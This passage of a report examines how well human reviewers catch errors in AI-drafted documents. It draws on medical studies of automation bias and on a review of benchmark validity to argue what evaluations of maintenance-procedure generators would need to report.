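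Medicine has better evidence on missed errors. In the 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues described earlier, most of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with errors in drafted replies to patients. They sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, according to epocrates. Medical Economics reports that 19 of the 20 sent at least one reply containing an error.

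Those figures also show why counting edits is a poor way to measure review. If the ranges apply to each erroneous draft, between seven and nine physicians sent it unedited, while 13 to 15 left the error at least partly uncorrected, so at least four must have edited the draft without fully correcting the error. A company that counted every edited procedure as a successful review would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

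Reviewers do much better in some settings. The clinicians mentioned earlier who edited speech-recognition notes cut significant errors by about 88%. Remembering what they or the patient had said may have helped them. If reviewers of System A's procedures caught 88% of dangerous errors, about 0.06% of procedures would still contain one when they reached workers. If they caught 30%, about the rate in Biro and colleagues' experiment, the figure would be 0.35%, nearly six times as high.

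Experience helps, but a wrong suggestion can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

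| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made the suggestions themselves rather than taking them from a working system, so the exact percentages may not apply in a hospital, let alone a workshop. Rating an image also takes more judgment than checking a torque value. But a maintenance reviewer is in a similar position when the draft is already on the screen and earlier drafts have been correct. Dangerous errors might also be harder to notice when they are rare. The radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in three of every ten later cases, while a reviewer of System A's procedures would see a dangerous error in one of every 200 procedures.

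Because dangerous errors are rare, measuring how many get past review is slow if a company waits for them to occur. At System A's rate, it would need about 20,000 procedures to collect 100 dangerous errors. It is much faster to plant errors in the drafts awaiting review, as researchers can do to test graders. If the reviewers found 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 22% to 40%. The company would have to list the planted errors and remove every one before the procedures went into use.

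### What benchmark papers report

Few tests of language models provide the information these calculations require. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test of maintenance safety would have poor construct validity if its scores depended mostly on writing style.

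Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some random selection of test items, which makes it much easier to generalise from a sample to real work, was used in 17.1%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 13.0% included human ratings of the answers. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example.

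These percentages are approximate because they depend on how reviewers read the papers. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had an agreement of 0.524 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. The review covers only conference papers published up to 2024, so it leaves out the maintenance studies discussed here, most of which appeared later or elsewhere.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist that benchmark developers can publish with their results. It covers defining what they are measuring, scoring its components separately, choosing representative test items, justifying the sample size, reporting uncertainty and analysing the errors. MEDAI-LLM-SUMM is a narrower checklist for medical summaries.

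The general checklist would have exposed several of the problems in the maintenance tests, such as unclear definitions and averages without confidence intervals. But it doesn't cover how harmful the errors are or how many a human reviewer would catch. A developer could complete every item for System A and System B and still recommend System A. To support a claim about dangerous errors, the developer would also have to publish the severity ratings, the number of independent procedures behind them, the share of planted omissions that graders caught, and the weights that relate the test to real work.
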